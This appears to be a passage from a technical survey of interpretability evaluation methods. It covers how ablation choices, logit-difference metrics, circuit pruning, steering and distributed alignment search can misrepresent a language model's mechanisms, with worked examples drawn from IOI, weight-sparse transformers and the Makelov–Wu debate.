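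Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend using the interaction as a diagnostic rather than trying to remove it. A large interaction indicates that a component's importance depends on the rest of the network, but the reason can't be inferred from its sign. The four backup heads that resemble Name Movers all have negative interactions, as expected if they were redundant. If they compensated for the Name Movers, their effects should grow when the Name Movers are removed, but three of the four effects barely changed. Another backup head, 10.2, had an interaction near zero, yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

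This weakens the simple account in which all the backup heads stay inactive until the Name Movers fail. It does not refute the original experiment, because Wang and colleagues measured direct effects on the output under mean ablation, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues resampled heads and measured total effects. The choice of intervention may itself have caused the disagreement.

### Choosing between two circuits

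If an ablation changes how the remaining components behave, it may also change which of two circuits looks better. In the preprint *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues call the change in the circuit's surroundings "context distortion". They tested whether it can give the worse of two circuits of the same size a better faithfulness score. Matching the sizes matters because a larger circuit would be expected to preserve more of the behaviour.

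They scored every circuit in two ways:

- Faithfulness, $F$, measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the intact model's on 100 prompts. (It is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) Geng and colleagues computed $F$ under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation.
- Held-out behaviour, $Q$, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the intact model's, including its mistakes. For Greater-Than, it is the share of completions that are valid years. Everything outside the circuit is always resampled, with three different source prompts for each test prompt.

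For a better circuit $B$ and a worse circuit $W$, a misranking occurs when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B).$$

The tests covered IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and an acronym task, plus ten InterpBench models with built-in circuits. To test the score separately from the search for circuits, Geng and colleagues first made candidate circuits by hand. They removed some components of each reference circuit at random and added the same number from outside it.

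Under resampling, $F$ misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of candidates on the four ordinary tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench models. Switching from resampling to zero ablation raised the rate on Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuit that $F$ wrongly ranked higher was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. No single ablation was worst in every case, since in comparisons between the published IOI circuit and its edited versions, the rate was 33.9% under mean ablation and 3.9% under zero ablation.

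Geng and colleagues then compared circuits found by automatic methods. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP 30 times on each task. Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. The table shows how often $F$ gave the better score to the worse of two circuits found by the same method, with the four ordinary tasks combined.

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
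|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Using a different score did not solve the problem. Under resampling, the overall rate was 18.0% for KL, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for a difference in probabilities.

### Is the yardstick reliable?

These rates are meaningful only if $Q$ ranks circuits reliably, but $Q$ also comes from an ablated circuit. When $F$ uses zero ablation, the misranking rate measures how often zero ablation and resampling disagree, but it does not establish that resampling is right. If Geng and colleagues had measured $Q$ under zero ablation, many of the same disagreements would have counted against resampling.

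The InterpBench models provide evidence from outside this loop, because their designers chose the circuits. On one of these tasks, zero ablation misranked the built-in circuit and an edited one in 129 of 180 comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points. The built-in circuit matched the model on 99.89% of answers, so a loss that large means zero ablation often ranked badly damaged circuits higher. This evidence is somewhat biased towards resampling, because the models' training swaps activations between inputs, as resampling does. The circuits should therefore survive resampling, but their training doesn't prepare them for zeros.

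Under resampling, $F$ and $Q$ put the circuit in the same kind of altered context, so the context alone is unlikely to explain why they disagree. They also measure different things. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 60% and "John" 40%. One circuit gives them 99% and 1%, and another gives them 49% and 51%. Only the first circuit reproduces the model's answer, but the second is far closer by KL divergence (0.02 compared with 1.18). The second circuit is not obviously the worse explanation of the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures need not agree, and ask whether following $F$ loses much of the model's behaviour in practice.

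For circuits found automatically and scored under resampling, misranking usually led to only a small loss in $Q$. Across the four ordinary tasks, the median loss among 959 misrankings was 0.67 percentage points. On a task with one answer per prompt, $Q$ is based on 300 answers, so this is a difference of two answers. Only 36 of the misrankings lost five points or more, which is 0.7% of all 5,316 pairs. The main misranking rates include pairs however small their difference in $Q$, so a new set of test prompts could easily change which circuit counts as better in many of these pairs. The misranking rates of 13.2% to 24.4% are therefore weak evidence that resampling leads researchers to choose seriously worse circuits. The evidence is stronger for zero ablation, where 506 of 2,192 misrankings lost at least five points.

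$Q$ is also less informative on some tasks than on others. The published IOI circuit scores 99%, and $Q$ generally falls as more of a reference circuit is replaced, which suggests that $Q$ detects damage. But the published Docstring circuit scores only 34%, and some automatically found circuits score slightly higher, so choosing among them means choosing among poor reproductions of the model. Geng and colleagues add that even a perfect match in answers would not show that a circuit uses the model's mechanism.

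One test of whether context distortion causes misrankings used 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed in $Q$ by at least 0.5 points. It kept both circuits fixed but gave some of the connections outside them the values from the intact model's run on the same prompt. For each pair, the test used up to 50 random selections of connections, ranging from about 80% of the eligible groups down to 5%. A selection counted as a repair if $F$ then ranked the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts.

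A repair was found for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. This shows that the ranking depends on what the circuit receives from outside, and that a small part of that input can determine it.

It is weaker evidence that the original context made $F$ choose wrongly. Many of the pairs were close, and with 50 attempts, at least one could easily pass by chance. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing on both sets of prompts, at least one would pass 99.5% of the time. Geng and colleagues point out that restored connections may also supply information that the circuit could not compute itself. They did not run matched random controls. Applying the same search to pairs that $F$ had ranked correctly would show how often restoring intact signals reverses a right choice.

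## How can a metric look successful when the behaviour has changed?

Suppose a model assigns a logit of 12 to the right answer to a question, 9 to a rival answer and 8 to a third token. An intervention lowers the first two logits to 5 and 1 and leaves the third at 8. The logit difference between the right answer and the rival has risen from 3 to 4, which looks like a stronger preference for the right answer, but the model now outputs the third token. Ignoring other tokens, the probability of the right answer has dropped from 94% to 5%.

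| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | 4 |
| Probability of the right answer, counting only it and the rival | 95% | 98% |
| Preferred answer out of those two | Right answer | Right answer |
| Preferred token overall | Right answer | Third token |
| KL divergence from the original output | 0 | 2.91 |
| Log probability of the right answer | −0.07 | −3.05 |

The logit difference and the two measures that count only two answers don't detect the change because they exclude the third token. Researchers often have a good reason to restrict the answers. GPT-2 small sometimes gives another word a higher probability than either name in an IOI sentence, and comparing only the names isolates the choice between them. But with this restriction, an intervention can ruin the rest of the output without affecting the score.

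Checking whether the model still outputs the same token, out of its whole vocabulary, catches the change but misses a loss of confidence. If the three logits had ended up at 8.1, 8 and 8, the model would still output the right answer, but with a probability of 36%.

KL divergence detects both a new output and a loss of confidence. It doesn't show which tokens' probabilities changed, and it can be tiny when the model switches between two nearly tied answers. Averaging it over prompts can also hide a change that affects only a few of them.

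The right answer's logit fell by 7 and the rival's by 8, so the difference rose only because the rival's logit fell further. Raw logits are ambiguous, though, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. If the third token's logit had also fallen by 7, the right answer would now have a probability of 96%. Log probabilities avoid this ambiguity because they take the other tokens into account.

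### A restored margin with both logits falling

In the Stroop task from psychology, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) adapts this idea to language models. (This Wang is not the first author of the IOI paper.) A prompt temporarily redefines a familiar word, for example making "doctor" mean "forest", and then asks for a word related to "doctor". The target is "forest" and the distractor is "hospital". A neutral version of the prompt redefines a word with weaker associations, such as "class", and keeps the same target and distractor.

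The metric is the target's log probability minus the distractor's. For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, this margin was 16.8 with "class" and 8.0 with "doctor". The model preferred "forest" to "hospital" both times, so accuracy on these two words would not reveal the interference. The average margin was lower with the familiar word in all 11 model settings Wang tested.

To find out what restores the margin, Wang copied activations from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. These tests used antonyms, such as "small means big" with "tiny" as the distractor. Patching the activations at the defined word, the target word in the definition and the word in the later question restored 92% to 106% of the lost margin. A control took the activation at the target word from a different item and the other two from the matching neutral prompt. The table shows how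 each patch changed the logits relative to the unpatched conflict prompt.

| Model | Matching patch: target | Matching patch: distractor | Control: target | Control: distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.39 | −3.13 | −12.79 | −5.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −6.97 | −11.05 | −16.48 | −13.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.17 | −3.72 | −8.04 | −6.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | −1.78 | −5.60 | −16.92 | −8.03 |
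| OLMo-1B | −1.38 | −3.41 | −7.68 | −5.50 |

The matching patch hardly raised the target logit in any model. It restored the margin by lowering the distractor logit more than the target logit. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, both logits fell sharply, as in the invented example, yet the patch recovered 92% of the margin. This may be harmless, because both logits may also be low on the neutral prompt the patch is meant to imitate. Comparing the patched run with the neutral run over the whole vocabulary would show whether the drop is harmless.

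The distractor's logit alone would be even more misleading than the margin. It fell further under the control patch than under the matching patch in all five models, but the control made the margin worse because the target's logit dropped sharply. Wang notes that the other item used for the control usually also has a different target word. The control may therefore have promoted that word, so a fairer test would use another item with the same target.

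### Measuring agreement on the model's errors

A circuit can also match a model's average score and still give different answers on the prompts that the model gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, a preprint from September 2026, therefore measure agreement separately on the model's successes and errors. If $\hat{y}_C(x)$ is the circuit's answer to prompt $x$ and $\hat{y}_M(x)$ is the model's, the two scores are

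$$A_\text{ok} = \Pr[\hat{y}_C(x) = \hat{y}_M(x) \mid \text{the model is right}]$$

$$A_\text{err} = \Pr[\hat{y}_C(x) = \hat{y}_M(x) \mid \text{the model is wrong}]$$

To reproduce an error, the circuit must give the same wrong answer as the model. On IOI, the only candidates are the two names, so an error means GPT-2 small prefers the subject to the indirect object. This happened on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues scored the circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the successes.

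| IOI circuit | Ablation | Normalised faithfulness | Successes reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 26 heads | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Published, 26 heads | Resampling | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| ACDC | Resampling | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| EAP-IG | Resampling | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
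| Edge Pruning | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Edge Pruning | Resampling | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

(Edge Pruning, like Edge-SP, learns which connections to keep.)

Under mean ablation, the published circuit has a normalised faithfulness of 0.956 but picks the right name on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. Overall agreement would hide this because the model rarely makes errors. The circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, but a rule that always picks the right name would agree on 99.1% while reproducing none of the model's errors.

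All four circuits had higher faithfulness but lower error reproduction under mean ablation than under resampling. A likely reason is that the mean-ablated circuits favour the right name more strongly, which raises the average logit difference and corrects the model's mistakes.

All three automatic methods searched for circuits that matched the model's full output distribution, including its wrong answers. But the model answered only 135 of the 13,000 search prompts incorrectly, so reproducing those errors could improve the overall match only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in a separate ACDC experiment, error reproduction rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on successes fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

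The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits fail to reproduce them. Gemma-2 2B gets 38% of the harder science questions in MIB's training set wrong, so the circuit search had many errors to learn from. Yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Fitting the replacement values did not help on IOI either. Optimal ablation replaces the output of each component outside the circuit with a constant trained to bring the circuit's output close to the model's. With these constants, the published IOI circuit reproduced only 10.0% of the model's errors.

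The gap between agreement on successes and agreement on errors should be read alongside both scores, because it can shrink when a circuit reproduces fewer successes. On the Docstring task, the published circuit's gap fell from 41.3 points under mean ablation to 8.2 under resampling, mainly because agreement on successes fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. Circuits do not always reproduce successes better than errors. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit on the same task reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the successes.

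These scores compare only the candidate answers, so a circuit that would output some third word can still count as agreeing with the model.

### Are the errors just close calls?

When a model answers wrongly, its top two candidates tend to have close scores, so even a small disturbance can reverse the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by pairing each error with a correct answer whose margin between the top two candidates was within 0.1 logits of the error's.

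On multiple-choice science questions, differences in margin often accounted for much of the gap between right answers and errors. A circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1 8B's connections reproduced 80.0% of the model's right answers on the harder set and 54.9% of its errors. Among right answers with margins like those of the errors, it reproduced only 46.7%, so it was poor at reproducing close decisions whether or not the model was right. Gemma-2 2B on the easier set still had gaps of 15 to 21 points after matching, at three circuit sizes. For subtraction, only 20 of 56 errors had a suitable match, too few to tell whether margins explained the gap.

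On IOI, matching shrank some gaps considerably but left all of them positive. The gap fell from 46.4 to 21.6 points for the EAP-IG circuit under resampling, but only from 84.3 to 80.1 for the published circuit under mean ablation. To leave a gap that large, mean ablation must have shifted the scores systematically towards the right name. The published circuit kept only about 15% of the errors, whereas with two candidates, noise equally likely to favour either name would leave the model's choice intact at least half of the time, even when the margin is tiny.

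### Restoring the missing heads

If the published IOI circuit lacks the parts that cause the errors, adding them should reproduce the errors. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 pairs of attention head and token position. They rewarded additions that reproduced more errors, and penalised circuit size and any large loss of agreement on successes. The search selected 63 additions, which made the circuit more than three times as large, counting each head once per position.

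On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, error reproduction rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on successes fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. That is 137 more errors reproduced and 106 fewer successes matched. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall agreement rose only from 98.60% to 98.72%, too little to distinguish the two circuits.

Two controls help rule out simpler explanations. Random additions with a matching structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, which suggests that making the circuit larger accounts for some of the improvement, but far from all of it. Shifting the original circuit's scores towards the subject, with a similar loss of successes, reproduced only 20.4%. The extension therefore carries information about which prompts the model gets wrong. It also improved both scores under resampling, although the search had used mean ablation. However, on a further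 5,200 prompts, agreement on successes fell by 0.85 points, exceeding the 0.5-point limit Zhang and colleagues had set.

They then traced the new errors through the circuit. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model ranks "Courtney" above the correct name, "Sara". The added heads carry information about the object, "bone", which changes how the S-Inhibition Heads affect the Name Movers. Copying the changed signal from the S-Inhibition Heads into the Name Movers of the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. When the added heads were given information from a prompt that said "snack" instead, the extended circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Holding the S-Inhibition Heads at their earlier values undid 68 of those corrections.

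This is good evidence for the route through the S-Inhibition Heads, but weaker evidence that the object itself causes the mistake. The model nearly always gets IOI right, so almost any change to a prompt it narrowly gets wrong might restore the right answer. Changing an unrelated word in the same way would be a useful control. Zhang and colleagues also do not know which property of the object matters.

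A circuit has to reproduce the model's errors if it is supposed to explain all the model's answers, but not if it is only supposed to explain how the model gets answers right. For example, a circuit for how GPT-2 small correctly identifies the indirect object can leave out whatever causes errors on 1% of sentences. Reproducing the errors also doesn't prove that the circuit and the model share a mechanism, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. On the harder science questions, adding a fitted correction to each answer's logit raised error reproduction for Qwen-2.5 0.5B from 38.5% to 62.8% without changing the circuit.

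### Weight-sparse transformers

Pruning methods can change the behaviour by finding a circuit that fails where the model succeeds. A recent dispute concerns models built to be easy to interpret.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

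The pruning method gives each node (a neuron or a single channel) a switch. When the switch is off, the node's activation is fixed at its average over the training text. Gradient descent adjusts the switches to minimise a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The target loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar training loss.

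The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP produces one signal for an opening quotation mark and another for whether the mark is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues found that their circuits still performed the task when they fixed every other node at its average value, and that removing the circuit's few nodes from the full model severely damaged performance. For three tasks, they also used patching to check their descriptions of individual nodes. The most convincing test concerns a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, so pruning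 could not have created the result.

### Circuits that solve the task in another way

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), a post from an Anthropic research fellowship, reproduces the main finding on small two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But the post gives four kinds of evidence that such circuits can work differently from the model.

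The researcher invented a task that no model would have learned. After "when rita went to the woods," the right continuation was "when", and after the same sentence about Leo it was "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "she" or "he" needed only about 10 nodes, so the method does find real abilities more easily. Still, finding a small circuit that performs a task well does not show that the model performs that task.

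One circuit for the real pronoun task used an attention head that attends back to the name in the full model. Pruning had removed the nodes that determine where the head attends, so in the circuit it attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. A reader of this circuit would miss the step in which the full model finds the name.

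Nodes also had different roles in the circuit and the full model. In one circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but it did not do so in the full model. Another node responded to female names in the circuit and to male names in the full model.

The clearest change in behaviour came from a simplified version of IOI. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him". The researcher pruned only on sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can then succeed by using the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's, but only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model completed 89% of the mixed-gender sentences and 81% of the same-gender sentences correctly. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability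 on same-gender sentences, so they used a rule that the full model could not have been relying on.

These tests do not show that the circuits published by Gao and colleagues are wrong, because the tests used other models and tasks and replaced removed activations with zero rather than their average. The researcher chose zero because it produced smaller circuits, but later regretted it. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, with around 100 extra nodes for the pronoun task. The researcher also wrote that the results count against the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on sparse training itself.

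### How pruning can exploit cancelling errors

A comment on the post suggests this can happen because a method that is allowed to remove any combination of nodes can make removals that do a lot of damage separately but cancel each other out.

Suppose four nodes contribute 4, 3, −3 and −2 to a logit difference, for a total of 2. Removing the second and third nodes leaves the total unchanged and halves the size of the circuit. The smaller circuit gets a perfect score, although both removed nodes contributed to the model's output. Restoring only the 3 raises the total to 5, while restoring only the −3 lowers it to −1 and flips the answer.

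A network with more nodes has more such combinations, and the search keeps whichever one scores best. This also weakens a defence of mean ablation that Gao and colleagues give in an appendix. They argue that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. That argument is reasonable for an ablation chosen in advance, but pruning searches for the rare combinations that help.

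Layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, creates a related loophole. Suppose the final activation has a size of 10, with a component of 2 towards the right answer. Rescaling the activation to a size of 1 reduces that component to 0.2. If pruning shrinks the whole activation to 1 and the useful component to 0.5, rescaling leaves the component at 0.5. The nodes now contribute a quarter as much as before, but their effect on the output is two and a half times as large. In the post, keeping the full model's rescaling factors made the circuits much larger. This improved one model's circuits on same-gender sentences but made another's worse, so it does not fully solve the problem.

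The commenter proposes an adversarial test. The researcher chooses the nodes to keep, and an optimiser then chooses which of the others to remove to make the circuit perform as badly as possible. In the four-node example, it would restore only the −3 and expose the circuit's flaw. The optimiser needs limits, or it could exploit random noise to break a sound circuit, so the commenter's team makes it use the same choice for a whole batch of prompts. Even then, the test will fail any circuit that leaves out a component working against the right answer. That is appropriate if the circuit is meant to be complete, but too strict if the claim is only that it can do the task.

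### What the original authors conceded

Gao and his co-authors had acknowledged some of this before the critique appeared. They write that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. In causal scrubbing, researchers test an explanation by replacing every activation that should be irrelevant under it with values from other inputs, and swapping activations that should be equivalent. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

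Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not fully meet this standard. The circuits passed on only some tasks when they simplified each node to two values, and replacing irrelevant nodes with values from other inputs was much harder than replacing them with averages. They also adjusted the scale and offset of the final logits after pruning, because the circuits were often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general. These concessions are hard to reconcile with the main text's claim that mean ablation verifies that the circuits faithfully implement the model's computations.

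Their test of removing the circuit from the model does not answer the critique either. It shows that the model needs those nodes, but a node can be necessary in both the model and the circuit and do different things in each. To check this, researchers have to compare the node's activations before and after pruning, as the post did, or test a prediction on the intact model, as Gao and colleagues did with the long lists.

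### Side effects of steering

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations, and researchers often judge it by how strongly the output shows the intended concept. That score can rise while the rest of the answer gets worse. A model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge might mention it in every sentence and ignore the question, or repeat "bridge" until the text stops making sense.

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, therefore uses three scores. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for how well it follows the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero:

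$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer that scores 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 0 for fluency has an ordinary average of 1.33 but an overall score of 0. With a fluency of 1, its overall score would be 1.5. The overall score makes it hard to succeed on the concept alone, but it does not show which of the three scores was low, so the separate scores are still worth reporting. It also provides little information about side effects outside the rated answers, such as a loss of factual knowledge or a change in how the model handles harmful requests. Testing for these requires separate prompts on which the steering should have no effect.

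A numerical task makes side effects easier to measure. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution, including its mean and spread. The researchers then tried to change the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100.

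In one experiment, researchers took the average activation for lists with a mean of 700, subtracted the average for lists with a mean of 300, and added half the difference. This moved the mean prediction towards 500 but also made the predictions much more spread out. A researcher who checked only the mean would have called the intervention a success.

This happens because the activations for different means lie along a curve, and the midpoint of a straight line between two points on a curve is usually off the curve. On a circle with a radius of 1, for example, the midpoint between two points a quarter-turn apart is only 0.71 from the centre. When Sarfati and colleagues moved the activations along the curve instead, the mean changed and the spread stayed close to 100. Steering along a direction from linear probes caused similar problems. A version that followed the curve through a series of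 probes worked well only between about 300 and 500.

When the numbers in an ordinary list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predictions also became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to settle. A wide spread therefore does not prove that the steered activations are ones the model never produces without steering. Straight-line steering may put the model in a state partly like its ordinary uncertainty. Either way, the intervention changed the spread, which it was supposed to leave alone.

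The method also needs a known scale to trace the curve along, such as the mean of a list. Sarfati and colleagues tested it only on numbers, and note that such scales are harder to identify in ordinary language. For a concept like politeness, researchers may not know which other properties to check for unwanted changes.

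## Can a learned intervention create the effect it reports?

Some methods train the intervention to produce a particular output. This can make them more powerful than patching or steering with a fixed vector, but the trained intervention may change the output through a mechanism that the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

The main example is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. A network may store a variable as a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons, so copying neurons one at a time can transfer only fragments of it. DAS searches for the direction in four steps:

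1. The researcher picks a place in the network and a variable from a causal model of the task, which predicts the answer to a base input when the variable takes its value from a source input.
2. Starting from a random direction, the researcher copies only the part of the activation along that direction from the source run into the base run.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the direction so that the patched network becomes more likely to give the predicted answer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
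4. After training on many pairs, the researcher tests the direction on new ones.

With base activation $h_b$, source activation $h_s$ and a direction $d$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_\text{patched} = h_b + \big(d^\top (h_s - h_b)\big)\, d$$

The bracket is the difference between the two activations along $d$. Everything perpendicular to $d$ keeps its base value. DAS can also train several perpendicular directions and copy the values along all of them at once.

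On IOI, the variable could be whether the repeated name comes first or second. Suppose the base is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the source swaps the first two names. If the patch transfers only the position of the repeated name, the Name Movers should avoid "Mary", the first name in the base sentence. A successful patch therefore makes the model answer "John".

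The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the predicted answer. MIB's causal-variable track also uses this score. A high IIA on new pairs shows that the direction can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the network itself uses the direction, because step 3 trains the direction to raise IIA.

### The illusion in two coordinates

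*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how DAS can succeed at a place the network does not use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between inputs, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is zero on every input, but the output would change if it weren't. Let the base activation be (−1, 0), the source activation (1, 0), and the output equal to the second coordinate.

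Copying the entire activation gives (1, 0), so the output stays at 0. The activations differ by (2, 0), which has a component of $\sqrt{2}$ along $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Copying only the part along $d$ therefore adds $\sqrt{2}\,d = (1, 1)$ to the base, which gives (0, 1) and changes the output to 1.

| What to copy | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Entire activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
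| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, −1) | −1 |

Copying along the diagonal direction changes the output because that direction mixes a coordinate that distinguishes the inputs with one that affects the output, neither of which does both. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant. Copying along the perpendicular diagonal has the opposite effect, so the two effects cancel when everything is copied.

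DAS is likely to find such a direction. Patching along a direction at an angle $\alpha$ from the first coordinate changes the output by $2\cos\alpha\sin\alpha = \sin 2\alpha$. This change is largest at 45°, so training that rewards a larger change moves the learned direction toward the diagonal.

### The same effect in GPT-2 small

MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them into an output of 768. A subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions therefore has no effect on the output. Activations in this subspace can still differ between inputs, because the MLP computes them from the residual stream.

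Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction in the layer-8 MLP that encodes the position of the repeated name. This MLP comes after the S-Inhibition Heads and before the Name Movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, through which all earlier information at the final position must pass. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. At 100%, the two names would have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name would have the higher average logit.

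| Where | What to copy | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Entire activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP | DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP | DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream | Entire activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream | DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | DAS direction without the part Name Movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

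In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, removing the part that doesn't affect the Name Movers makes little difference. The residual direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention between the two names, compared with an expected 0.03 or so for random directions. This is good evidence that DAS found something the model uses in the residual stream, but its finding in the MLP is doubtful.

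In another test, the researchers trained DAS on the activations of an MLP with random weights, scaled to give outputs of the usual size. Adding the resulting change to the real MLP's output reduced the logit difference even more than the direction from the real MLP did. The MLP therefore does not need to have learned anything about the task to produce this effect. It only has to receive the position information and be able to write to the residual stream.

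Another possible reading is that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, and DAS separates them by copying only one. Makelov and colleagues concede that their measurements do not rule this out, but they find it less likely. Directions of this kind should exist in almost any MLP that lies between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all these MLPs contained strong signals that cancel almost exactly. The random-weights result supports their view, since the effect appears even without learned signals.

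They found similar directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. Patching one direction could make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. They also showed that such patches closely resemble ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to an MLP's weights. This helps explain an earlier finding that ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

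### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their main argument is that a representation the network uses will usually have a disconnected part too, because inputs can also differ in ways that later layers don't read. Removing this part could therefore make a genuine direction fail the test.

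Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper. For an input $x$, the network computes the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals $x$. Copying the third coordinate, which carries the signal, from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. This coordinate's direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that vector raises the output only to 1.8.

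This example depends on a scaling choice. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Scaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, which is the full effect. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example it removes the illusion. More generally, if a direction is exactly the one along which two activations differ, patching along its connected part, scaled to length 1, always has the same effect on the MLP's output as patching along the whole direction.

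The toy network is also a poor test case because its output is a single number. Once the disconnected part is removed, every direction with any influence on the output lies on the same line, so the rescaled test also passes the illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where 768 dimensions remain.

Wu and colleagues also argue that an IIA of 4.2% means DAS failed to find anything, given that GPT-2 small gets about 91.6% of these prompts right. When they repeated the experiment, they got similar results, with an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components contribute to the position signal, so changing one of them can matter without flipping the answer. Wu and colleagues object that a percentage of the logit difference can exaggerate tiny changes. If the right answer's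 probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves but the behaviour barely changes.

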